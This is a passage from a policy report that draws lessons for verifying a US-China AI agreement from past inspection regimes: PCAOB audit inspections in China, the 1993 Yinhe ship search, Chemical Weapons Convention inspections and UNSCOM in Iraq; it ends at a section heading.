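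The PCAOB may question anyone who worked on an audit it is examining. Davis Polk reports that PCAOB investigators question witnesses directly and make their own transcripts, while Chinese officials "take part in and assist in" the interviews. A Chinese accountant might say less with an official in the room. But the official's presence makes it harder for the Chinese government to claim later that the accountant spoke without permission.

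China required the PCAOB to work from Hong Kong. The Congressional Research Service thought this kept the Americans at a distance and might let China control what they saw and whom they met. Hong Kong is part of China but has its own legal system and border controls. The mainland's data laws restrict transfers there, so Beijing could review papers from mainland offices before they reached the inspectors. Covid may also have been a reason, because the mainland still quarantined arriving travellers, while Hong Kong ended hotel quarantine that September.

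### The first inspections

More than 30 PCAOB staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November 2022. A second PCAOB *FACT SHEET* (2022), issued that December, reports that they inspected two firms, the mainland firm KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong, and examined eight audits.

The PCAOB chose five of the eight at the start. It added one more at each firm after learning about audits in which that firm had assisted the main auditor. It chose the eighth because of something one of the firms disclosed on the first day of fieldwork. The inspectors could therefore follow up on what they learned after arriving. This matters in any inspection because a host that knows the full list in advance can prepare for it.

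The PCAOB's inspectors read thousands of pages in Hong Kong. To test the agreement, the PCAOB asked to take documents away at two points, midway through the fieldwork and at the end, and the Chinese authorities met both deadlines. The CSRC also produced the witnesses the PCAOB had listed, and investigators finished taking their testimony on 11 November.

On 15 December the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time and withdrew its 2021 finding of obstruction. The CSRC welcomed the decision, according to China Briefing's *US Securities Body Gains Full Access to Audit Records*. In a statement carried by CCH, SEC chair Gary Gensler was more guarded, saying China had kept its promises "at least in 2022".

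The PCAOB published its first inspection reports on the two firms on 10 May 2023. Nicodemus, the editor of the trade publication Compliance Week, reported that all four audits inspected at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong had serious deficiencies. This means that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion, but not necessarily that the company's accounts were false. The PCAOB had already said that the early findings were similar in type and number to those from first inspections in other countries.

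These results are some evidence that the access was real. If Chinese officials had been able to steer the Americans towards prepared files, the inspectors would probably have found fewer problems. But eight audits are a small sample, and nobody outside the process can check whether the inspectors saw everything.

### Audit inspections since 2023

The PCAOB has used its access to punish Chinese firms as well as inspect them. In November 2023 it fined three firms and four people a total of $7.9 million, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*. In July 2025 it permanently barred a Hong Kong firm over its audit work for three companies, including the coffee chain Luckin (Bloomberg Tax, *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day*, 2025).

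By then the inspections also faced a threat from Washington. In May 2025 Republicans on a House committee advanced a measure to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC. CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB* (2025) reports that the Senate parliamentarian struck it out, and that Williams resigned in July at the request of the new SEC chair, Paul Atkins. An agreement that depends on inspectors can weaken even if the host is cooperating, because the inspecting state can lose interest in them.

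In February 2026, Atkins told the Senate Banking Committee that oversight of Chinese auditors would be "one of the main issues" for a newly appointed board, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reported that the new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. Senators Tim Scott, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, then wrote to Atkins, backed by all 13 Republicans on the committee and five Democrats. They wanted tighter control of Chinese companies on American exchanges, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. There is no known finding that China has broken the agreement.

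The inspections continued through all of this, and China now allows them on the mainland as well as in Hong Kong. After 2022 it was unclear whether inspectors would get access to the mainland, which National Law Review's *PCAOB confirms complete access to inspect and investigate Chinese auditing firms* called important to the system's future that year. In October 2026 the PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, where he watched inspections in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC in Beijing. It was the first visit to China by a head of the PCAOB, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026).

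### The state-owned companies that left New York

On 12 August 2022, two weeks before the agreement, five large state-controlled companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange: PetroChina, the oil refiner Sinopec, Sinopec's Shanghai subsidiary, the aluminium producer Chalco and the insurer China Life. The companies said that their American shares were only a small part of their total shares and that the listings were costly to maintain.

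That explanation is plausible, since all five kept their listings in Hong Kong and Shanghai. But five companies controlled by the central government are unlikely to have made the same decision on the same day by chance. The Financial Times had reported in July that Beijing planned to sort companies with American listings by the sensitivity of their data, and that those with the most sensitive data would leave the American exchanges. The CSRC denied it. In January 2023, after the PCAOB had declared its access complete, two large state-owned airlines announced that they would also leave.

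Inspectors could still reach some sensitive records after the departures. The PCAOB inspects past audits, so leaving an exchange protects a company mainly from inspections of later ones. The PCAOB says it deliberately chose audits of the kinds China had previously refused to open, such as those of large state-owned enterprises. The Congressional Research Service reported in September 2022 that the first selections included no companies managed by the central government. Both accounts can be true, because provinces and cities also own large companies, and the PCAOB added audits later.

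Beijing most likely accepted inspections more easily because some of its most sensitive companies were leaving American stock exchanges. This does not mean that China hid papers the PCAOB had already asked for.

Companies can also keep secrets out of the records earlier, by withholding them from their auditors. Under Chinese rules, as Davis Polk describes them, companies bear the main responsibility for protecting sensitive information, including when they deal with auditors. If an auditor never receives a secret document, the PCAOB can read the complete work papers without learning that the document exists. An AI company could similarly keep some training runs out of the logs it prepares for inspectors.

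Removing a site from inspection under an AI agreement would do much more damage than removing a company from an exchange. The PCAOB exists to protect American investors, and it has little need to inspect a company's auditor once those investors no longer hold the company's shares. An AI cluster that leaves the inspection system is at least as dangerous as before. A government could also move chips to a military site secretly before the first inspectors arrived, whereas the five companies left the exchange publicly. An AI agreement would therefore need to settle the list of sites and chips early.

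### From company accounts to AI records

The audit inspections weaken the claim that Chinese secrecy law makes it impossible for American inspectors to read sensitive Chinese records. Beijing made that argument for years but changed its position when the consequences of refusing became serious enough. The published summaries of the agreement include no limit on the inspectors' citizenship, and China knew they worked for an American regulator when it admitted them.

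Usage logs are the closest AI equivalent to work papers. Both record what an organisation did, and an expert can sample them, ask for more and question the people who wrote them. As in audit inspections, an AI agreement could let inspectors add to their list of records after arriving and make the most sensitive entries view-only. The two kinds of record may also overlap. Alibaba, for example, is listed in New York and runs large AI clusters, and its auditor has to be satisfied that the equipment in its accounts exists.

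American inspectors could read Chinese companies' logs in Hong Kong, as they did with audit papers. The United States would not need a special territory for this, because an American company could show Chinese inspectors its logs in a supervised office far from its engineers. Neither arrangement would work for counting chips, because inspectors would have to visit the data centers where the chips are installed.

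The comparison is much weaker for training code and model weights, because a training method that an inspector remembers is worth far more to a rival than the details of a contract. PCAOB inspectors also look for auditors' mistakes, so they have little professional interest in how the audited company makes its products.

China also had an unusually strong reason to agree. It could keep about 200 companies on the world's largest stock market by opening some files, and the United States could remove them by law without giving up much itself. The United States has no comparable leverage over Chinese AI companies, particularly now that China has been willing to go without American chips.

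Only the American side is known to have carried out inspections under the agreement. China Justice Observer's *China and US sign audit oversight cooperation agreement* reports that, according to the CSRC, the agreement binds both sides equally and lets each inspect audit firms in the other's territory. But China has little reason to inspect American audit firms, because American companies do not generally list their shares on mainland exchanges. American regulators could therefore accept reciprocity with almost no downside. They would find it much harder to accept in an AI agreement, because China would have strong reasons to send inspectors.

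## The search of the Chinese ship Yinhe in 1993

In 1993 American officials took part in a search of a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, although China never formally accepted an American inspection. The search took place in a Saudi port under Saudi authority, and the Americans attended as experts advising the Saudis. The search was for chemical weapon ingredients, and it found none. Chinese officials have cited the case ever since as a reason to doubt American intelligence.

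### The accusation

The Yinhe left the Chinese port of Dalian on 15 July 1993. American intelligence agencies believed it was taking two chemicals to Iran: thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, an ingredient of nerve gas. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the agencies had learned earlier that summer that Iran had placed a large order for such ingredients from China. The Chinese government said the cargo for Iran was paper products, metals and machine parts, which the ship would unload at Dubai.

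Like any state inspecting on the basis of secret information, the United States risked having the evidence removed if it told Beijing what it suspected. John Tkacik, then the State Department's lead China analyst, described how American officials handled this in a 2001 interview excerpted in *Spy vs. Spy* (van Heijst, 2018). They first asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether Chinese law allowed the sale of the chemical abroad, and learned that it did not. They named the ship only after it had left Chinese ports.

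From 23 July, American diplomats pressed China privately, hoping it would call the ship home. On 7 August, a Chinese assistant foreign minister summoned the American ambassador to protest, saying an investigation had found the accusation groundless. Chinese state television reported the protest, which made the dispute public.

By then the Yinhe had reached the Gulf, with American warships following it. Richards (1993) reported in *US thwarts 'suspicious' cargo ship* that the United Arab Emirates, under pressure from Washington, would not let it dock at Dubai. Other Gulf states also turned it away, and a supply vessel had to bring the crew food and water. The ship spent 24 days at sea before a port would take it.

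### Who would search the ship

Washington first insisted that its own warships search the Yinhe, and Beijing refused, according to the Roanoke Times' *China Rebukes U.S. Error* (1993), an Associated Press report. Secretary of State Warren Christopher said his government was "determined to inspect the ship", as The Independent's *US cargo threat* reported. But the United States had no right under international law to board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas because of its cargo. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries had begun signing that January, was not yet in force.

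China objected more to American authority over the ship than to Americans seeing the cargo. In its protest of 7 August, it suggested that the two countries jointly inspect the Yinhe at its first unloading port in the Middle East, according to the Roanoke Times' *Chinese Ship Stopped by U.S* (1993). That would have put American officials on board a Chinese ship, but in a commercial port and at China's invitation. If China had let the US Navy board the ship, it would have been accepting that the United States could stop Chinese ships when it chose.

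By late August the two governments were close to a compromise, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993). The Yinhe would dock at Dammam, in Saudi Arabia, and Saudi officials would direct the search. Saudi Arabia was on good terms with both countries, having bought missiles from China some years earlier. It would also have legal power over the ship, which the United States lacked, because a merchant ship is subject to the law of the country where it docks. American officials avoided calling the arrangement a "deal", apparently because Beijing held that Chinese shipping was not negotiable with the United States.

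The two governments described the search slightly differently. In a written statement on 4 September, the State Department presented it as led by Saudi officials and thanked the Saudi and Chinese governments for "facilitating" it. China's foreign ministry said Chinese and Saudi officials searched the ship with support from American experts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. Neither government described the Americans as inspectors in their own right, and news reports from the time called them experts or observers.

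The Americans may have done more than these descriptions suggest. Tkacik recalled that about 23 people from the CIA went to Dammam, along with staff from the American embassy in Riyadh. He said the CIA team went straight to the container it suspected and opened it. He was speaking eight years later and seems to have followed the search from Washington. He also remembered only one suspect container, while reports from 1993 put the number at 24 or more. But if his figure for the CIA team is roughly right, the United States sent far more people than it needed to answer the Saudis' questions.

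### What the search found

The search began on 28 August and took about a week. Before it ended, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the cargo loaded in China, including the goods for Iran, contained neither chemical. The State Department replied the same day that the inspection would take at least several more days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Weapons Chemicals Found on Gulf Ship, China Says* (1993). The searchers went on to examine every container on the ship, more than 600.

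They found toys, ballpoint pens and other harmless goods, Tkacik said. Sources in Saudi Arabia told the Associated Press that the ship also carried some chemicals, but apparently not the ones the Americans were looking for. China said that American and Saudi officials then jointly signed a report that the search had found no chemical weapons material.

The State Department confirmed the result on 4 September. Its spokesman, Mike McCurry, called the inconvenience to the ship and to the Saudi and Chinese governments "unfortunate" but did not apologise, the Los Angeles Times reported in *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. He said the original information had come from several credible sources. The next day China demanded a public apology and $13 million in damages, but it received neither.

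Some American officials still believed privately that the ship had left China with the chemicals on board, and that the crew had since unloaded them or dumped them in the sea. *Yinhe incident shows US bad light*, an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, ridiculed this theory because the US Navy had watched the ship closely throughout the voyage. Tkacik considered two other explanations, that the intelligence was simply wrong or that China had planted it to embarrass Washington, but he could never establish which was true.

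Di Hua, a former engineer in China's missile programme who had moved to Stanford University, gave a different account in February 1994. He said the chemicals had been on the ship's original loading list but Chinese customs had stopped them from leaving. China had learned of the planned shipment by intercepting an American agent's report, according to the Stanford University News Service's *U.S. caught in its own game playing on arms control, scholar says*. His account would explain why the Americans were so confident and why the containers held nothing suspicious, but it relies on unnamed sources in China.

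The search could not settle the question, because it showed only what was on the ship at Dammam, not what had been on it at Dalian. Similarly, an AI inspector who could only look at the chips would have difficulty telling whether they had been used for a forbidden training run that had already ended.

### How China has used the incident

China immediately used the failed search to attack other American accusations. In late August the United States had imposed sanctions on China for allegedly selling parts of M-11 missiles to Pakistan, again citing intelligence. Chinese officials and journalists described both accusations in the same language, to suggest that American intelligence could be wrong about the missiles as it had been about the ship. The foreign ministry dismissed such intelligence as "hearsay or self-invented stories" and accused the United States of "hegemonism". The mistake gave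 other countries a reason to ask for better evidence next time, though it didn't show that the missile accusation was false.

Tkacik said that after 1993 Chinese officials brought up the Yinhe when Americans claimed to have intelligence about Chinese exports. At a congressional hearing in April 2001, Joseph Fewsmith, a China scholar at Boston University, said that it had become a standard Chinese example of American bullying. The political scientists Joseph Cheng and Ngok King-lun found that memories of the Yinhe influenced how Chinese people saw the collision that month between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter near Hainan. Chinese media have claimed that the United States cut off the ship's satellite navigation signal, and have cited this as a reason China built its own system, BeiDou.

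These complaints are mostly about the accusation and the blockade, rather than about Americans looking inside the containers. Di Hua also thought Washington should have warned China privately and worked with it to improve customs checks. Discussing a separate dispute over nuclear tests, he said Chinese leaders believed they would lose face and invite more demands if they gave way to public pressure.

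A second search, in December 1993, gives his view some support. The Asian Senator, a German ship carrying cargo from China, stopped in Saudi Arabia, where inspectors found banned chemicals. American officials said that China had cooperated fully and had agreed that the goods should not have been there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banned Chemicals Found on Ship With Cargo From China*. There was no public confrontation this time, even though the search found banned goods. The case was easier for Beijing because the ship was not Chinese and nothing suggested that the Chinese authorities had known about the shipment.

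An AI agreement would need to plan for mistaken accusations. If Washington demanded to see a data centre in Hangzhou and found nothing wrong, Beijing could cite the failure for years whenever Americans asked to see another. The agreement could require the accusing government to raise its suspicion privately first, and specify who announces the result and whether a mistaken accuser pays for the disruption. Routine visits to every large cluster would cause less trouble, because neither government would have to accuse the other before sending inspectors.

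### Advisers on a third country's team

The Saudi arrangement let China say that it had opened its ship to Saudi officials in a Saudi port and had conceded nothing to the US Navy, while the United States had its own experts at the open containers. Their presence mattered when the search found nothing. If only the Saudis had searched, US officials who thought their intelligence was "solid gold", in Tkacik's phrase, might well have assumed that the Saudis had missed something. China also benefited, since an American signature on the report cleared the ship more convincingly than a Saudi signature alone could have.

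The Americans' expertise was a good reason to include them. Di Hua pointed out that only a specialist in chemical weapons could tell what chemicals like these were for, and that few customs officers would recognise them. A third-country team inspecting an AI company might also lack expertise, because many of the people who best understand how frontier models are trained work in the United States or China. A permanent commission of third countries could train its own specialists, but a team assembled quickly would probably need advisers from one of the two rivals.

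Calling a rival's nationals "advisers" rather than inspectors makes them easier to accept politically, but it does nothing to protect the host's secrets, because an adviser standing beside an inspector sees whatever the inspector sees. China had very little to lose from this at Dammam, where the containers held toys and pens. At an American AI company, a Chinese adviser who read the training code beside a Swiss inspector would pose the same risk as a Chinese inspector, and the same export rules would apply.

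The company could keep the adviser in another room and let the Swiss inspector come out to ask questions. The adviser would then learn less, but Beijing would have to rely on the inspector's description of the code. Beijing would lose the main advantage Washington had at Dammam, where its own people saw the evidence.

The arrangement would also be hard to repeat inside either country. Saudi Arabia could search the Yinhe because the ship was in a Saudi port, but it would need Chinese or American permission to inspect a data centre in Hangzhou or Texas. The closest AI equivalent would be a Chinese company's cluster in a third country such as Malaysia. Malaysian officials could inspect it under their own law and bring American advisers, much as the Saudis did. This could be useful, since Chinese companies have used advanced American chips in data centres abroad, but it would not cover clusters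 in China itself.

The case also does not show that China would agree to such a search under ordinary conditions. It accepted the Saudi plan after its ship had been stuck at sea for weeks, and the United States has no comparable way to isolate a data centre inside China. Beijing had also had time to find out what the Yinhe was carrying, and a source familiar with its position said this was the reason for the delay. A government that expects to be cleared has good reason to let inspectors in, so China's consent in 1993 is weak evidence of what it would do if it had something to hide.

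## Chemical weapons inspections in the United States and China

The United States and China already admit foreign inspectors to private chemical plants and to places that hold, or once held, chemical weapons. Both ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997. The convention bans these weapons and requires members to open relevant sites to inspectors employed by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague.

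Most OPCW inspections are routine visits to sites that a country has declared. A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere in the accused country, including at a military base. The rules on inspectors' nationality are much stricter for challenge inspections than for routine ones.

### How many inspections each country has received

China claims to have received more OPCW inspections than any other country. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, puts the total at 701 by the end of 2024, including 508 at civilian industrial sites. It gives no breakdown of the other 193, but they would include visits to places where Japanese troops abandoned chemical weapons during the Second World War. By March 2025 the total had reached 710, according to the Ministry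 of Foreign Affairs' *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025).

China has received many inspections partly because its chemical industry is large. China declared 1,347 facilities in 2016, 26 per cent of the world total, and received 38 inspections, according to *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)* ("Report on China's implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention").

The United States began later, because it did not declare its industrial sites until March 2000. It completed its first industrial inspection that May and had hosted 67 by February 2006, according to BIS. BIS (2008) reported that inspectors came about once a month, and the agency marked the hundredth inspection around the end of that year. These figures are old and leave out military sites, so they can't confirm China's claim to the record. OPCW inspectors also spent years at US Army sites watching the destruction of the American stockpile,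 which ended in 2023.

Permission from one Chinese agency might not bind the others, which would be a problem for an American AI inspector. For chemical inspections, a joint body of several ministries coordinates the visits, and an office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles the daily work. Provinces have their own offices, as do some cities and counties with large chemical industries. Beijing could set up something similar for data centres.

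### Which nationalities may inspect

Inspectors must be citizens of member countries, and the OPCW has to recruit them from as many parts of the world as possible. The treaty text published by the OPCW bars them from taking instructions from any government. On paper, then, a Chinese citizen inspecting an American plant works for the OPCW rather than the Chinese government.

A host does not have to rely on that. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification*, part of its Verification Annex, require the OPCW to send every member the names, nationalities and ranks of its proposed inspectors. A member has 30 days to refuse anyone on the list and need not give a reason. It can also object later to someone it has accepted, with effect after another 30 days. (Countries have a similar right to refuse nuclear safeguards inspectors.)

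This right has two limits. Once the OPCW has notified a country of an inspection, the country can't remove anyone from the inspection team, so it can't use an objection to delay the visit. And if a country refuses so many people that the OPCW struggles to do its work, the head of the OPCW must refer the matter to the Executive Council, which is made up of 41 member governments. Neither limit would stop China from refusing every American on the list, or the United States from refusing every Chinese citizen, as long as enough other inspectors remained.

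The inspection totals don't record inspectors' nationalities, so they don't show whether a Chinese citizen has inspected an American site or an American has inspected a Chinese one. The treaty permits both, but it also lets either government reject the other's citizens as inspectors without giving a reason.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* bars any "national of the requesting State Party or the inspected State Party" from the inspection team. If the United States accused China of hiding a chemical weapons plant, neither American nor Chinese nationals could inspect it. The rule protects against spying by inspectors from the accusing country and cover-ups by inspectors from the accused country.

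The accusing country can ask to send an observer, who may be one of its own citizens. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected country "shall, as a rule, accept the proposed observer". It can still refuse, but the final report must record the refusal.

An accepted observer may travel to the edge of the site and stay in touch with their embassy throughout the inspection. The inspectors must keep the observer informed of what they find, though they can ignore the observer's advice. The host decides how far inside the observer may go. The Americans at Dammam in 1993 had more access than this, since they stood at the open containers.

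These rules are untested. BIS's undated *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* records that no challenge inspection had taken place anywhere in the world, and none is known to have happened since. The United States has repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but has not requested a challenge inspection. The United States and China have accepted the nationality rule in a treaty, but that is weaker evidence than admitting an inspection team under it.

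The rule would fit awkwardly into an AI agreement between the two countries. The MIRI draft lists challenge inspections as one way to find hidden chips, but Scher and colleagues also want the United States and China to be able to verify compliance independently. Under the chemical weapons rule, each would have to rely on inspectors from third countries to investigate its most serious suspicions. However, Article IX of the convention also allows any two members to arrange inspections between themselves by mutual consent.

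The convention also deals with misconduct by inspectors better than a direct arrangement between rivals might. OPCW inspectors have diplomatic immunity, which continues to protect their official acts after they leave, but the head of the OPCW can waive it if the immunity would obstruct justice. Under a direct arrangement, if a Chinese official stole secrets from an American AI company, normally only the Chinese government could waive their immunity, and it would have little reason to.

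### The American implementing law

Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in October 1998 to give the treaty effect inside the United States. Two of its main protections, search warrants and a ban on sending samples abroad, began as conditions that the Senate attached when it approved the treaty in April 1997.

The act controls who enters a site. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, an FBI agent must accompany every inspection team, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. BIS leads and hosts the visits to declared industrial sites, according to its *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*. Officials from the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies cannot accompany inspectors, so a company need not fear that admitting the OPCW will lead to a fine for an unrelated violation. For the same reason, an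 AI law could keep out officials who enforce export controls or competition law.

The president decides whether to object to a proposed inspector, and no court can review the decision. Under the act, the president is to give great weight to a reasonable belief that the person has been involved in terrorism, has committed a serious crime, or would endanger national security or the country's "economic well-being". The economic ground is broad enough to cover a Chinese inspector whom the president thought likely to take an American company's secrets back to China.

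Inspectors may not see a company's financial, pricing, personnel, patent or research data unless the convention requires it. The company decides who takes chemical samples, and no sample may go to a laboratory outside the United States.

Under the U.S. Code, a company can also refuse entry "for any reason or no reason". The government must then get a warrant from a judge. For a routine inspection, it needs an administrative warrant, which the judge must issue promptly if the government shows that the treaty covers the site and that the OPCW chose it properly. For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that someone has broken the law. Wilfully blocking an authorised inspection is illegal.

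The criminal warrant would be a serious obstacle if Congress copied it into an AI law. If Beijing suspected a forbidden training run in Texas because of something its spies had learned, it would have to give American officials enough evidence to persuade an American judge, which might expose its source. Beijing might prefer to withhold the evidence, and then the inspection would probably not take place. Random visits would avoid this problem because the government would need only the easier warrant.

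### Whether the act weakened the treaty

The act's most controversial provision, now in the U.S. Code, lets the president refuse an inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States".

The act allows the US president to cancel a challenge inspection of the United States, which is hard to reconcile with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty obliges every member to permit these inspections. Its Executive Council can stop one within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, but neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. A host may protect national security secrets during an inspection, but it must then make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in some other way. If other countries passed laws like the US act, any of them could refuse an inspection when suspected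 of a violation.

The ban on exporting samples causes a smaller problem. If inspectors and their hosts disagree about a result, a second test in an independent laboratory abroad could settle the dispute. Under the ban, any second test must be done in the accused country, so the accuser has less reason to believe the result.

Supporters of the act can reply that it allows the president to refuse an inspection but doesn't require it, and no president is known to have done so. A refusal would also hurt the United States, since other members would treat it as a sign of guilt. Keeping samples in the country protects companies, since a foreign laboratory might discover a company's formula while looking for nerve gas, and inspectors can still have the samples tested on site or in an American laboratory. Without such protections, the Senate might have rejected the treaty, and the OPCW would then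 have had no access to American sites.

This reply is convincing for routine inspections, which the United States has hosted regularly under the act, but less so for challenge inspections, because none has ever been requested and no president has had the chance to refuse one. A similar power to refuse inspections would do more harm to an AI agreement, since Beijing would certainly demand the same right. With only two members, there would also be no wider group of governments to press whichever one refused.

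### Managed access at a chemical plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed rules on managed access that the United States and China have both accepted. These rules apply to challenge inspections and, according to the treaty text in Acts Online's *Activities Not Prohibited under this Convention in accordance with Article VI*, to routine visits to ordinary chemical plants.

Suppose inspectors visit a pesticide factory whose equipment could also make nerve gas. The company's main secret is the temperature and pressure at which it runs its process. Staff first brief the inspectors on the layout and safety rules, for no more than three hours, and point out what they consider sensitive. The inspectors then propose a plan, and the two sides negotiate over what the inspectors will see.

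Before the inspectors go in, the company may clear papers from the offices, cover equipment and displays, and log off its computers. It can limit sample tests to checking whether the banned chemicals, or the substances they break down into, are present. That would answer the inspectors' question without revealing the recipe for the pesticide. If the site has many buildings, the company can ask the inspectors to choose a certain number to enter. The inspectors then see only part of the site, but the company cannot steer them away from a particular building. In exceptional cases, the company may let only one or two inspectors into a sensitive area.

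The host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden has nothing to do with chemical weapons. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

Other rules limit what inspectors can do and what they can take away. They may interview staff only with the host's representatives present, and the host can object to questions it considers irrelevant. They may not operate the plant themselves. They bring equipment that the OPCW has approved and protected against tampering, and the host can check it on arrival. They must not keep material that proves irrelevant. After a challenge inspection, the host sees a draft of the report and can ask for confidential details to be removed.

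BIS helps American plants with all this after notice of an inspection, according to its *Lessons learned from industry inspections*, and publishes a guide for plant managers, the *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*. A site can also have a standing agreement with the OPCW. The model agreement in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clarification of Possible Non-Compliance with the Convention; Challenge Inspection Procedures* includes agreed rules for photography and can include the host's own rules for controlling information.

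### The same steps at a data centre

Most of these steps would work well for counting chips. The host could log off its screens, cover the cages that hold other customers' machines, and let inspectors choose which halls to enter. It could open a few server cabinets to show that their contents matched the inventory. The rules on equipment would reduce the fear of planted devices, though an agreement between only two countries would need a neutral body to look after the equipment.

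The vehicle rules for challenge inspections would also make it harder to remove racks of chips before a count. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site, and the inspectors can later check departing lorries.

Chemical weapons inspection rules would not prevent the removal of data from an AI site. A finished model's weights fit on a few storage drives, and inspectors may not search people or private cars leaving the site. The host can also wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into an undeclared site. A chemical plant would have difficulty removing every trace of nerve gas in that time, but an AI company could delete its logs in minutes. An AI agreement would need much faster access, or a copy of the logs that the host could not alter.

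Managed access would work only partly for those logs. Logging off the computers would hide the records inspectors need, so the host would have to show them on a separate screen with customers' names and other private details removed. A better method, modeled on the limit on chemical testing, would be to have a program search the full logs and report only whether any training run had exceeded the agreed size. Inspectors would not learn the company's plans, but they would still need a way to confirm that the program worked as claimed and that the logs were complete.

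Training code is much harder to protect. At the pesticide factory, the company can hide its process settings and still let inspectors test for nerve gas. Inspectors looking for a banned training method have no such test and must read the code. Sending only one inspector would not help much, because the rule against keeping irrelevant material can't apply to what that person remembers. A company could also argue that its training code is research data, which the American act lists as protected information, so an AI law would need to drop that protection or make a clear exception to it.

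Inspectors could not check a model's weights by looking at them, as they might check a room from its doorway, because a useful check would require running the model or repeating part of its training. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can ask plant staff to carry out an operation for them. An AI company's engineers could similarly run the tests without giving inspectors a copy of the weights, but the inspectors would have to trust that the engineers had tested the right model.

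## Iraq's expulsion of American inspectors in 1997

In November 1997 Iraq expelled the American members of a United Nations inspection team but said everyone else could stay. In response, the UN withdrew nearly all the remaining inspectors. Iraq had long accused the Americans of spying, and in 1999 the US government admitted it had eavesdropped on Iraqi security forces with the inspectors' help.

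### Inspectors on loan

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM, in April 1991 as part of the ceasefire that ended the Gulf War. UNSCOM had to make sure Iraq gave up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Its inspectors could enter any site without notice, copy any record and install monitoring equipment. Unlike a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, Iraq had no right to strike a name off the list of inspectors.

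UNSCOM had little money of its own. It spent $25 million to $30 million a year, while governments lent it aircraft, equipment and experts worth about twice as much, according to UNSCOM's *United Nations Special Commission*, a history on the UN website. Governments usually kept paying the people they lent. In July 1995, for example, Britain had 15 people working for UNSCOM in Iraq and New York, a minister told Parliament (Hansard (1995)).

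Iraq said that Americans ran UNSCOM. "We are in a situation where the adversary is the judge," Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz said, according to the news agency IPS. His complaint had some basis, because UNSCOM's findings affected how long Iraq would remain under economic sanctions, and the United States was one of the strongest supporters of those sanctions.

Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who led UNSCOM, replied with staff figures at a United Nations (1997) briefing. Of his 180 staff, 22 per cent were Chilean, 14 per cent American and 11 per cent British. These figures probably understate American influence, because the Chileans flew the helicopters, while Butler's deputy was American and the United States supplied the U-2 spy plane that photographed Iraq for UNSCOM. Butler also argued that honest scientists of any nationality would reach the same conclusions from the same data.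 That answers the charge of bias, but an inspector who reports honestly to the UN can still tell his own government what he saw.

### The expulsion

On 29 October 1997 Aziz demanded that UNSCOM's American staff leave Iraq within seven days and that the U-2 flights end. Only ten of the 100 staff in Baghdad were American. Butler suspended operations the same day. He told reporters at a United Nations (1997) briefing that no country had the right to choose the UN's staff by nationality, and that if Iraq could exclude Americans today it might exclude the British tomorrow.

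UNSCOM tried to resume work on 3 November with Americans on its teams, and Iraq blocked them. Iraq later told the Security Council that the inspections planned for 9 to 12 November could have gone ahead without Americans, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 17 November 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1997). Butler found that Iraq's list of Americans to expel included British, Canadian and Danish staff.

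China's ambassador, who was president of the Security Council that month, criticised Iraq for interfering with UNSCOM's monitoring equipment, the Acronym Institute reported. On 12 November China joined a unanimous Council vote to ban foreign travel by Iraqi officials who had obstructed the inspectors.

Iraq responded the next day by ordering the Americans to leave at once by road. Six of them drove to Jordan that night, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Baghdad Expels Americans; U.N. Team Pulls Out*. Butler then flew about 70 other staff to Bahrain and left nine in Baghdad to look after the equipment. He refused to give reporters their nationalities.

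If Butler had let the other inspectors carry on, he would have given Iraq a veto over his staff. But pulling them out left the UN almost unable to see what Iraq was doing, which made it easier for Iraq to cheat. Iraq had already moved two fermenters, vessels for growing microbes, out of monitored areas. Butler said they could produce significant quantities of a biological weapon within a week, though he did not claim that Iraq was using them this way.

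Russia broke the deadlock on 20 November by reaching an agreement with Iraq that let UNSCOM return with its full staff, including Americans, and inspections resumed two days later (UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*). They had largely stopped for more than three weeks. Iraq did get a small concession when *Letter dated 22 November 1997 from the Executive Chairman* (Butler, 1997) passed on a recommendation that more governments lend experts, partly to make the teams more international.

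### Scott Ritter's team

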